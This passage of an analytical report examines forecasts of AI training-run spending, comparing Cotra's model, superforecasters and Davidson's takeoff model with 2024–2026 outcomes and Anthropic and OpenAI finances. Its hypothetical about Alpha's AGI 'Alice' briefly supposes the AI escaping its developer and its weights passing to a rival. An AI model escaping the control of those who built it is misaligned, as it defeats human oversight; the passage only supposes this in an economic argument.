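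Cotra was unsure about the ceiling and thought it could be better estimated by starting with the profit a company would make from a transformative model and working back to a rational investment. She guessed that actual spending was more likely to fall short of that amount than to exceed it, since companies might be unable to raise the capital.

The date at which her path meets the ceiling follows from these assumptions. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth, 1% of it would be $243 billion in 2025. If spending doubles every d years, it reaches the ceiling t years after 2025, when

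2^(t/d) = 243 × 1.03^t

so that t = ln 243 / (ln 2 / d − ln 1.03). The table gives the result for each doubling time, with spending in 2020 dollars.

| Doubling time | Largest run in 2030 | In 2035 | In 2040 | Reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, as in Cotra's text | $5.7 billion | $32 billion | $181 billion | 2042 |
| 2.3 years, from her figures for 2025 and 2040 | $4.6 billion | $22 billion | $100 billion | 2045 |
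| 2.5 years, as in Hadshar's comparison | $4 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion | 2047 |

By then the ceiling would be between $400 billion and $470 billion.

### Two earlier ceilings

Others had used similar limits to argue that the growth of AI spending was about to slow. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford to continue this trend. Even with hardware getting cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned to play the board game Go. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, within about four years, and $200 billion,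 or 1% of US GDP, within five or six. A thousandfold fall in the price of compute would let the trend continue for only three or four more years.

Lohn and Musser (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*. The trend implied a training run costing more than $450 million at the end of 2021, and one costing more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. They expected growth to fall below the trend within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

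Both papers were right about that. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost only $40 million, and they measured growth of 2.4-fold a year rather than nearly tenfold. But a spending ceiling gives only the latest date by which growth has to slow. Carey called his figures upper bounds, and on his trend someone would have run a $200 billion experiment by 2024. The largest known run from that year cost about one five-hundredth as much.

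### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk. They worked in teams, argued in writing and summarised their reasons. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model, and too few AI specialists answered them for a separate analysis.

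The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar inferred from their medians for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which puts the largest run of 2050 at about $300 million. The top of their range for 2050 was around $1 billion, the amount Cotra had forecast for 2025. If spending doubled every 8.4 years, it would not reach Cotra's ceiling until about 2190.

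Forecasters with low estimates mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They argued that the largest runs had cost about $10 million for several years, that Google and Meta were cutting costs, and that language models were running short of training data. They also expected cheaper chips and better methods to offset any increase in model size. One team cited an AI Impacts post with the same dates and sums as Carey's, and took the approaching limit as a reason to expect low spending. Another suggested that companies might soon realise that the recent spending was just researchers showing off. Forecasters with high estimates started from company budgets and megaprojects, as Cotra did.

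Much of this disagreement was probably about the incentive assumption. Cotra's path after 2025 assumes that a transformative model looks achievable. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, the survey's definition of transformative AI. Someone who thinks transformative AI is that unlikely has little reason to expect a company to spend $100 billion on it.

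With Cotra's inputs, her model gives a probability of about 46% that the compute for a transformative model will be affordable by 2050. Replacing her figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' medians lowers the probability to about 20%. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending accounted for more of this change than any other input.

In August 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra wrote that a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports that in August 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought there might be a $10 billion model by 2025.

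### Scoring the final run

The answer to the 2024 question probably depends on the cost of GPT-4.5's training run, which OpenAI carried out between about May and September of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $400 million, 11 times the superforecasters' median. Even the lowest figures give $130 million, nearly twice the top of the superforecasters' range. Counting hardware wear instead of rent might halve the central estimate, but it would still be almost six times their median.

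Cotra's forecast was more accurate for that year. If spending doubled every six months to reach $1 billion in 2025, a run in mid-2024 would have cost between $125 million (if spending reached $1 billion at the end of 2025) and $500 million (if it did so at the start).

Cotra's forecast for 2025 itself was too high. Of that year's runs with public cost estimates, the most expensive was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. This is about $400 million in 2020 dollars, or 40% of her forecast, and more than ten times what the superforecasters' path implies for 2025. Cotra expected the developer of the largest run to keep it private, and a secret run two or three times as expensive as Grok 4's would make her forecast correct, but there is no public evidence of one.

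The gap has since widened. Cotra's forecast rises to about $1.4 billion for 2026, while Poleg's chart still put the record for a training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. If the first billion-dollar run comes in 2027, as Epoch AI projected from the trend up to 2023, Cotra will have been about two years early. Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion model was too high by more than Cotra's, while the superforecasters' forecast was too low.

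### Scoring development compute

Cotra's $1 billion was for one training run. Her multiplier of 2 to 10 implies that the whole project would cost $2 billion to $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for 2025, near the top of that range. The comparison is loose, because a company develops several models at once and Cotra's multiplier also covers salaries and data. Still, she was roughly right about the size of the budget. The same multiplier applied to the superforecasters' path gives at most $380 million, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's projected 2025 spending.

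| | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest final run, 2024 | $125 million to $500 million (implied) | $35 million | about $400 million |
| Largest final run, 2025 | $1 billion | $38 million (implied) | $490 million |
| One developer's project, 2025 | $2 billion to $10 billion (implied) | $76 million to $380 million (implied) | about $9 billion (development compute) |

The outcomes are in nominal dollars. Adjusting them for inflation would lower them by about a fifth, which would not change any of the conclusions.

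Cotra did not foresee how the money would be divided. In 2024, OpenAI's development compute cost about 12 times as much as its largest run, slightly outside her range, and the gap grew in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on development compute had nearly doubled. OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, and it could not quickly expand those stages to the scale of GPT-4.5's whole run. It could have paid for a larger final run in 2025, but it had better uses for the money.

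This makes the cost of the final run a poor measure of willingness to spend. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend "pretty close", but it compares annual growth rates and defines spending broadly, as money for chips and data centres. That verdict is fair for her sense of how much money would go into AI but generous for her forecast of spending on a single run.

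Cotra's forecast of spending on development compute may already be too low for 2026. Her path and multiplier imply $3 billion to $14 billion for a project that year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, though this includes serving customers. Development took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. At those shares, OpenAI would spend $30 billion to $37 billion on development in 2026, more than twice the top of Cotra's range. Its spending would fall within her range only if development's share dropped below 28%, which is possible for a company whose number of users is growing fast. Cotra expected spending to go from doubling every six months to doubling about every two years. Growth in spending on final training runs has slowed at least that much since GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's total compute spending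 was still tripling each year.

### Spending beyond the sums reached so far

Cotra thought that promising results alone would lead companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run, and that the prospect of AGI would become the main incentive at $1 billion. The most expensive known run still cost only a few hundred million dollars, so it is little evidence of how much more a developer would pay for a single run if AGI seemed within reach.

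Development budgets are better evidence. As models improved, the companies building them raised and spent far more money. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This growth supports the incentive assumption up to budgets of tens of billions of dollars a year. But a company with a popular product and no interest in AGI would also buy more chips as its sales grew. The two explanations predict different spending only when a developer has to spend far more than its existing business can justify.

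A run at Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP would be a test of that kind. In 2026, it would cost more than $300 billion, over 600 times as much as Grok 4's run. Epoch AI puts the world's capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, but many companies share that spending, the assets last for years, and most of the compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI developers. Meyer quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, as saying that for anyone to spend 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Investors and legislatures would have to commit the money before the run had produced anything, so they could judge only by earlier models.

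## The trillion-dollar project: would the prize justify the spending?

In one AI safety thought experiment, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create an AGI called Alice, which then escapes and competes with Alpha. The story is mainly about who ends up in control, but it also assumes that the incentive to build AGI is strong enough for a company to spend that much. A trillion dollars is about three times Cotra's ceiling for spending on a single training run in 2026.

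An AGI could be worth many trillions of dollars to the world and still be a bad investment for the company that builds it. The company would keep only part of the value, it might fail, and its investors would have to wait for their money.

### From the value of AGI to a return

Suppose Alpha spends the whole trillion at the start. If it succeeds, it begins to earn profits after a delay of D years and goes on earning them for n years, until competitors or newer systems end its advantage. Its annual profit is a share s of V, the value that the AGI creates in a year. Let p be the probability of success and r the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors require. The expected profits are then worth, today,

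p × s × V × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / (r × (1 + r)^D)

The project pays if this comes to more than $1 trillion.

A cautious figure for V is $10 trillion a year. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates that AI that did a fifth of workers' work would be worth about that much, since about half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to workers. An AGI could do far more than a fifth. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) uses an r of 15% a year after inflation for AI companies, from a published range of 10% to 25%.

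The other inputs are guesses, chosen to make the project modestly profitable. Alpha keeps 10% of the value, and its customers get the rest through lower prices and better products. It has a 50% chance of success, waits two years, and then earns profits for five.

On these assumptions, a successful Alpha earns $1 trillion a year. Those profits are worth $2.53 trillion today if success is certain. With a 50% chance of success, their expected value is $1.27 trillion, which exceeds the project's cost by $267 billion. The table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

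| Input | Starting value | Breaks even at | Fails at, for example | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value created per year | $10 trillion | $7.9 trillion | $5 trillion | −$366 billion |
| Share that Alpha keeps | 10% | 7.9% | 5% | −$366 billion |
| Probability of success | 50% | 39% | 30% | −$240 billion |
| Delay before profits | 2 years | 3.7 years | 5 years | −$167 billion |
| Years of profit | 5 | 3.6 | 3 | −$137 billion |
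| Cost of capital | 15% | 21% | 25% | −$139 billion |

Several small setbacks can also combine to cause a loss. With a 45% chance of success, a 9% share and a delay of two and a half years, Alpha loses $43 billion, though none of these changes would make it lose money alone.

The example is pessimistic in treating failure as a total loss. If Alpha spent $600 billion of the budget on chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, it would still own hardware worth $338 billion after two years. Selling that hardware after a failure would lower the break-even probability from 39% to 33%. But the failure of a trillion-dollar AGI project might well depress the price of AI chips just when Alpha needed to sell.

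Success here requires alignment, because an AGI that escapes or can't be trusted with real work would earn Alpha little. Each extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth about $25 billion to Alpha, so it would gain by spending up to $127 billion on alignment research that raised its chances from 50% to 55%. A six-month delay would cost about $86 billion and be worthwhile if it raised the chances by 3.6 points. These figures exclude the harm a misaligned AGI could do to everyone else, so if Alpha acted in its own interest, it would spend less on alignment than the public would want.

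### Why money might follow the prize

Tuoi Tre News' *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* (2026) reports that investment in AI has already exceeded what earlier investors put into railways or the internet. Those investors also expected large returns, but AGI would be a bigger prize than railways or the internet if it could do most of the work people now do.

Davidson built this expectation into a model of how AI progress might speed up. When he wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, but he thought systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions to annual output, and probably hundreds of trillions. He expected governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to "wake up" to this difference. He thought they would do so at the latest when AI was producing that much value, and probably much sooner, because of impressive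 demonstrations. In the computer version of the model, this happens once AI can automate 6% of tasks.

From then on, the speed at which manufacturers can make chips and developers can concentrate them on one training run replaces money as the main limit in the model. The yearly growth factors below are Davidson's assumptions, which he called "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

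| After "wake up" | Growth per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute worldwide | 1.25-fold (plausibly 1.1 to 1.5) | 10% of world output |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | about 2.1-fold | 10% |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6-fold at first, later 1.25-fold | follows from the rows above |
| Spending on chip research | 1.2-fold | 3% of world output |
| Spending on AI software research | 1.3-fold | not given here |

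He based the 1.25-fold growth on the expansion of the chip maker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and the time needed to build a chip factory. He derived the limit of 10% of world output from the roughly 60% that goes to wages. If AI does the work of human brains, buyers might pay a comparable sum for the chips that run it, but he reduced the figure greatly to allow for other costs.

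Together, the two 10% limits allow a single run to cost 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, well above Cotra's ceiling. Davidson defended this sum by pointing out that AI would by then be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Even so, a trillion-dollar run would take years in the model. Grok 4's run cost $490 million. Growing from there at his rates, spending would reach $1 trillion in about 8 years if the largest run's share of world compute could grow a thousandfold, 14 years if it could grow a hundredfold, and 24 years if it could grow only tenfold. The last two cases take longer because spending would have to wait for new chip factories. He measures spending at constant chip prices, so the total in actual dollars could rise faster as buyers bid against one another.

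The faster growth matters because building AGI would still take much more effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). According to Open Philanthropy's abstract, Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much as one able to do 20% of them.

Paul Christiano has made a more general argument that investors will provide the money. If someone can raise enough to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, would probably have produced a less capable system that could still transform the economy and earn its builder extraordinary profits for half a year. Somebody should therefore have built the earlier system. If investors reason like this at every stage, they will fund the best opportunities long before a project becomes absurdly profitable, so a successful project might return three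 times its cost but not thirty.

On this view, we should expect Alpha's margin to be thin, because competition among investors would drive up the price of chips and researchers until only modest returns were left. But Alpha's trillion would then buy less compute. Even if the incentive assumption is right about how much would be spent, it could still lead to a far too high estimate of the training run's size.

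### Competitors and copied weights

In his argument, Christiano says little about who collects the profit. Once Alpha has trained Alice, anyone who obtains the weights (the numbers that training produced) has the same AGI without paying for the research. A rival called Beta might steal them or, as in the thought experiment, get them from the escaped Alice.

Suppose that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that a second seller cuts the industry's total profit in half, and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market. Alice's weights are then worth $50 billion to $750 billion to Beta, and even the lower figure would pay for a very serious attempt to steal them. (The original example's upper figure is $1.5 trillion because it leaves out the halving.)

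Alpha would keep between 25% and 45% of its former profit. If Beta entered at once, the expected value of Alpha's project would fall from $1.27 trillion to between $317 billion and $570 billion, far below its cost. Alpha would still lose money with a two-year head start. With three years as the only seller, it would make $45 billion in the better case and lose $36 billion in the worse. Halving the profit may also be too optimistic, since two companies selling the same software can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of running it.

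Several things would hold Beta back. Customers might stay with Alpha out of habit or distrust a stolen AGI, and courts could act against anyone selling it. If the AGI takes a lot of compute to run, Beta would also need many chips to serve many customers, and much of the profit would go to whoever owns the hardware. That helps Alpha if it spent most of its trillion on chips it still owns, but much less if Alice can run on a gaming PC, as Byrnes thinks an efficient AGI could. The cost of inventing an AGI may therefore be harder to recover if the AGI needs little compute to run.

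Davidson's model leaves this problem out because it does not derive investment from the profits companies expect. He has called this a significant weakness. He allowed that AI companies might fail to capture the value they create, and might be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion even after many people had recognized AI's potential.

### Investors who come round late

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment and economic growth feed each other, derives investment from the expected benefits. A hypothetical planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, AI and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. In the basic version, this planner foresees what AI will do and counts every benefit, whoever receives it. Real investors can do neither, so the basic version is a better guide to how much spending the benefits would justify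 than to how much companies will spend. Investment falls if users of the model add uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, with investors revising their beliefs as results arrive, or if they assume that investors ignore part of the benefit of research to others.

Experts still disagree about when AGI will come. Wachter and Wachter cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Fortune (2026) reports that Jim Reid of the Deutsche Bank Research Institute thinks AI is probably years away from showing up in productivity figures. An investor who agrees might assume a five-year delay for Alpha, which results in a $167 billion loss in the example.

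Beliefs can also change fast. Wachter and Wachter report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in only four years. And a large enough prize can justify the spending even if success is unlikely. They interpret Dario Amodei's predicted "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion altogether. If Alpha could keep 10% of that, an 8% chance of success would be enough to justify the spending. But governments might not let one company collect $5.2 trillion a year.

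A large training run may still be possible even if actors are slow to believe that AGI is worth the spending. Davidson describes one big actor buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a model with a hundred times the compute of any before it. The buyer would need to have the money ready, but such a run becomes more feasible the longer developers leave the world's chips spread over many uses.

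### Why believing in the prize may not be enough

Someone could be sure that AGI is worth trillions and still be unable to borrow a trillion dollars. A lender receives at most the agreed interest, however well the project does, but bears much of the loss if it fails. If the odds of success are even, as in the example, and a two-year loan of $1 trillion is secured only on the $338 billion of hardware that would remain, the lender would have to charge about 41% a year to expect a return of just 8% a year. Shareholders are a more natural source of money because they share in the gains, but they have to believe in the project, and few of them could invest that much.

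The best answer to this is to spend the money in stages. Suppose Alpha has only a 30% chance of success, which in the table means an expected loss of $240 billion. If it instead spends $200 billion first, finds out after a year whether its approach works, and pays the remaining $800 billion only if it does, the expected result becomes a gain of $352 billion at the same odds. In practice, the first stage would be less conclusive, and some abilities might appear only in the full-sized run. But staged spending fits how AI companies have grown so far, with each model helping to raise the money for the next. It also means an actor's compute budget can rise quickly after a success and stop rising just as quickly after a disappointment.

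A company with other businesses has a further advantage because it can pay for the project from their earnings or borrow against them. It may also have more to lose.

### Spending to avoid losing

The example so far assumes that Alpha loses nothing if it doesn't build AGI. If a rival is likely to build one anyway, a company that does nothing may lose its existing business. If Alpha owns an $800 billion business that a rival's AGI would destroy and its own would save, success is worth an extra $800 billion. For the single-stage project, with its 30% chance of success, that adds $240 billion in expected value, just enough to cancel the expected loss. The largest technology companies are worth several times $800 billion, so this motive could be strong if they take the threat seriously.

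Governments have the same motive, plus national security, and they do not need to collect the value of AGI as profit, because they gain from growth, tax revenue and military strength. They can also borrow cheaply. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year American government bonds at 2.7% after inflation. At that rate, the project in the example pays off if the government values its gain at just 4.6% of what the AGI creates, compared with the 7.9% that Alpha needs. This somewhat overstates governments' advantage, since they borrow cheaply partly because taxpayers carry the risk.

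However, rivalry can push total spending above the value of the prize. If three companies each spend $1 trillion and only one can win, together they pay $3 trillion for profits worth $2.53 trillion today. Each may still prefer this to leaving the field to the others. Wachter and Wachter cite 1980 work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz showing that companies in a winner-take-all research race invest more in total than they would if they cooperated. Very large spending on AGI would therefore be weak evidence that the prize was worth it, and the prospect of a poor return would not by itself prevent a trillion-dollar project.

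### What companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and an employee of the investment firm Point72, asked how much more productive AI must have become for the investment of five large technology companies to make sense. They were inferring what people believe from what they choose, a method economists call revealed preference.

In their model, the stock of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. With equipment losing a quarter of its value each year, that would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. If productivity then rises by a factor m, the companies have to expand the stock to 620 × m and keep replacing what wears out. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 this costs, in billions of dollars,

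620 × (1.75 × m − 0.75)

Actual and projected investment for those years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives m ≈ 2.7. This result does not depend on the 15% cost of capital, which cancels out provided it stayed the same. It does depend on the 2027 figure of $1,090 billion, for which none of the companies had issued guidance. The calculation also counts all of the 2022 investment as AI investment, although some of it went to things like Amazon's warehouses. Counting only the AI part would make m larger.

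A 2.7-fold jump is enormous by historical standards but far short of AGI. It raises the AI sector's output from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion a year, and adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The increase of roughly $1.5 trillion is for the entire sector, while Alpha alone has to make $1 trillion a year in profit. Companies could thus justify everything they plan to invest up to 2027 without expecting AGI. We can tell from the data that they have great confidence in AI as a business, but not how much they would pay for a machine that could do nearly everything.

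The calculation also can't show that the spending is wise, because it assumes that the companies are not, on the whole, destroying value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. A race for the same customers could also inflate the total. To test for this, they repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the implied jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So the result does not come from adding up five incompatible plans, though each plan could still be too optimistic. They also quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years, and if he is right, much of this investment will lose money.

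The same figures allow a rough check on Davidson's forecasts. The five companies' investment more than tripled between 2024 and the forecast for 2026, growing about 1.8-fold a year, compared with the 1.25-fold he expected for worldwide spending on compute after "wake up". Higher prices and spending on buildings explain part of the difference. The cost of the largest known training run has only about doubled each year. Davidson expected it to grow 2.6-fold a year, with developers devoting a rapidly growing share of the world's chips to one run. So far, they have spread their spending more widely than he assumed.

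For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities below are assumptions rather than estimates from the investment data. The last column compares Alpha's trillion dollars with what the whole AI sector would then invest.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP | AI's share of output | AI investment per year | Time to invest $1 trillion |
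|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion | 27 months |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion | 10 months |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion | 4 months |

In the moderate scenario, Alpha would need a sum equal to more than two years of the sector's total investment, and there would be few signs that AGI was close. In the singularity scenario, a trillion dollars would be less than a third of one year's investment, and a single company might be able to raise it. But by then AI would already be doing much of what Alpha hoped to sell.

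## What independent AI developers have obtained: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI began without large profits or data centres, and in 2026 each is spending tens of billions of dollars on compute. Unlike the imaginary Alpha, neither had to raise the whole sum before it had anything to sell. Both still rent nearly all of their chips.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), citing The Information, puts Anthropic's cloud bill at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The bill was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second, and nearly $10 billion in the third. Anthropic's bill has roughly quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's has tripled.

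This growth exceeded forecasts from the same year. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that in April the two companies expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion, which would leave about $15 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic will spend about $29 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter costs only as much as its third.

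On 2 November Anthropic amended its S-1, the registration statement for its stock market listing, to include third-quarter results. Revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

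Short-term purchases therefore made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. On that schedule, it would have ordered most of its compute for summer 2026 during 2025, when its revenue was less than a tenth as large. It could later afford far more than it had ordered, but the extra compute was available only at a premium.

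The filing also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, more than twice the compute bill. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of the loss to the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a lender might pay $1 billion for notes that convert into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value triples, the notes are worth $3 billion. The company records the $2 billion increase as a loss because it now owes the lender something more valuable, but it pays out no cash.

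Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year likewise mostly reflects a rise in how much investors thought the company was worth. Its operating loss for those six months was only $693 million, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion.

### OpenAI's fleet in a single run

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumed the capacity added each year powered the mix of chips Nvidia was then selling. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity.

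Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for the last figure is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, so the central estimate is probably close.

If OpenAI had used that whole fleet for one training run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have reached

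1.74 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about 12 times the compute of Grok 4's run. At the 15% to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

No company would normally devote its whole fleet to one training run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, so such a run would have cut off around a billion users and the revenue they bring in. The other half supported all of the company's research. In 2024, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's development spending. A run that used a tenth of a year's research compute within 100 days would occupy about 37% of the research chips for that time, or 18% of the fleet, and would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

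There are also technical obstacles to using all of OpenAI's chips in one training run. OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, and its fleet includes several generations of chips. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so distant or slower ones add less than their peak speed suggests. A developer that gave every chip to one run would also have none left to test the next idea or investigate problems with the run.

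A company convinced that one run would produce an AGI might still accept some of these sacrifices. Pausing its other research for 100 days would free half of the 2025 fleet and allow a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP without turning away customers.

### Revenue and equity

Sales now pay for a large part of the compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's revenue was 1.7 times Anthropic's compute bill, including training and research.

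Revenue can also fall short of expectations. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but by 47% in the third, and Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced the third quarter's increase by about $600 million.

Selling shares to investors lets a company order compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the website anintent. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its first filing in October, and Mowshowitz estimates that it still had $131 billion of that. At the end of September, its cash, short-term investments and available credit totaled $146.6 billion.

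The stock market listing in November added to this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, with the company selling 97% of the shares on offer and existing holders the rest. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports the final price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing. If 97% of that went to Anthropic, it could draw on about $225 billion in total, enough for more than five years of compute at the third quarter's rate.

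Cotra's 2020 forecast valued the technology giants at about $1 trillion, and Anthropic is now worth more than that. Its investors are paying about 22 times its annualised revenue, so they expect much larger profits later, though not necessarily an AGI.

### Long rental contracts

The largest AI compute figures in news reports are usually commitments to pay in the future. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its S-1 amendment of 2 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It raised the total to $900.9 billion in an amendment eight days later. The table compares the timetable for these commitments, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), with what the company has spent.

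| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on property and equipment, first half of 2026 | $0.5 billion |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments due before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| All commitments, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's $482 million of capital expenditure with the $321.4 billion of leases that the company had signed by June but that had not yet begun. Other companies buy the chips and construct the buildings, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent helps them borrow the money to do so.

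Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Another $213.8 billion is less firm because it depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or falls under contracts that can end early, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027.

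Some of the capacity Anthropic needs most urgently is also its least secure. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. With a second agreement, the rent rises to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill at the third quarter's rate. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also develops its own AI models, and Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it could remove Anthropic from the first site by early April 2027 and from the second by the end of May, before the long-term capacity meant to replace them arrives.

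As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at $68 billion a year and its costs other than compute stay at about $22 billion, excluding the donation charge. It would then have $46 billion a year for compute, or about $195 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $225 billion from its reserves and the listing gives $420 billion, about $30 billion less than the compute payments due by then. Modest growth would cover the difference, but if revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the shortfall would exceed $100 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the company has to honour its contracts while its customers can leave at any time.

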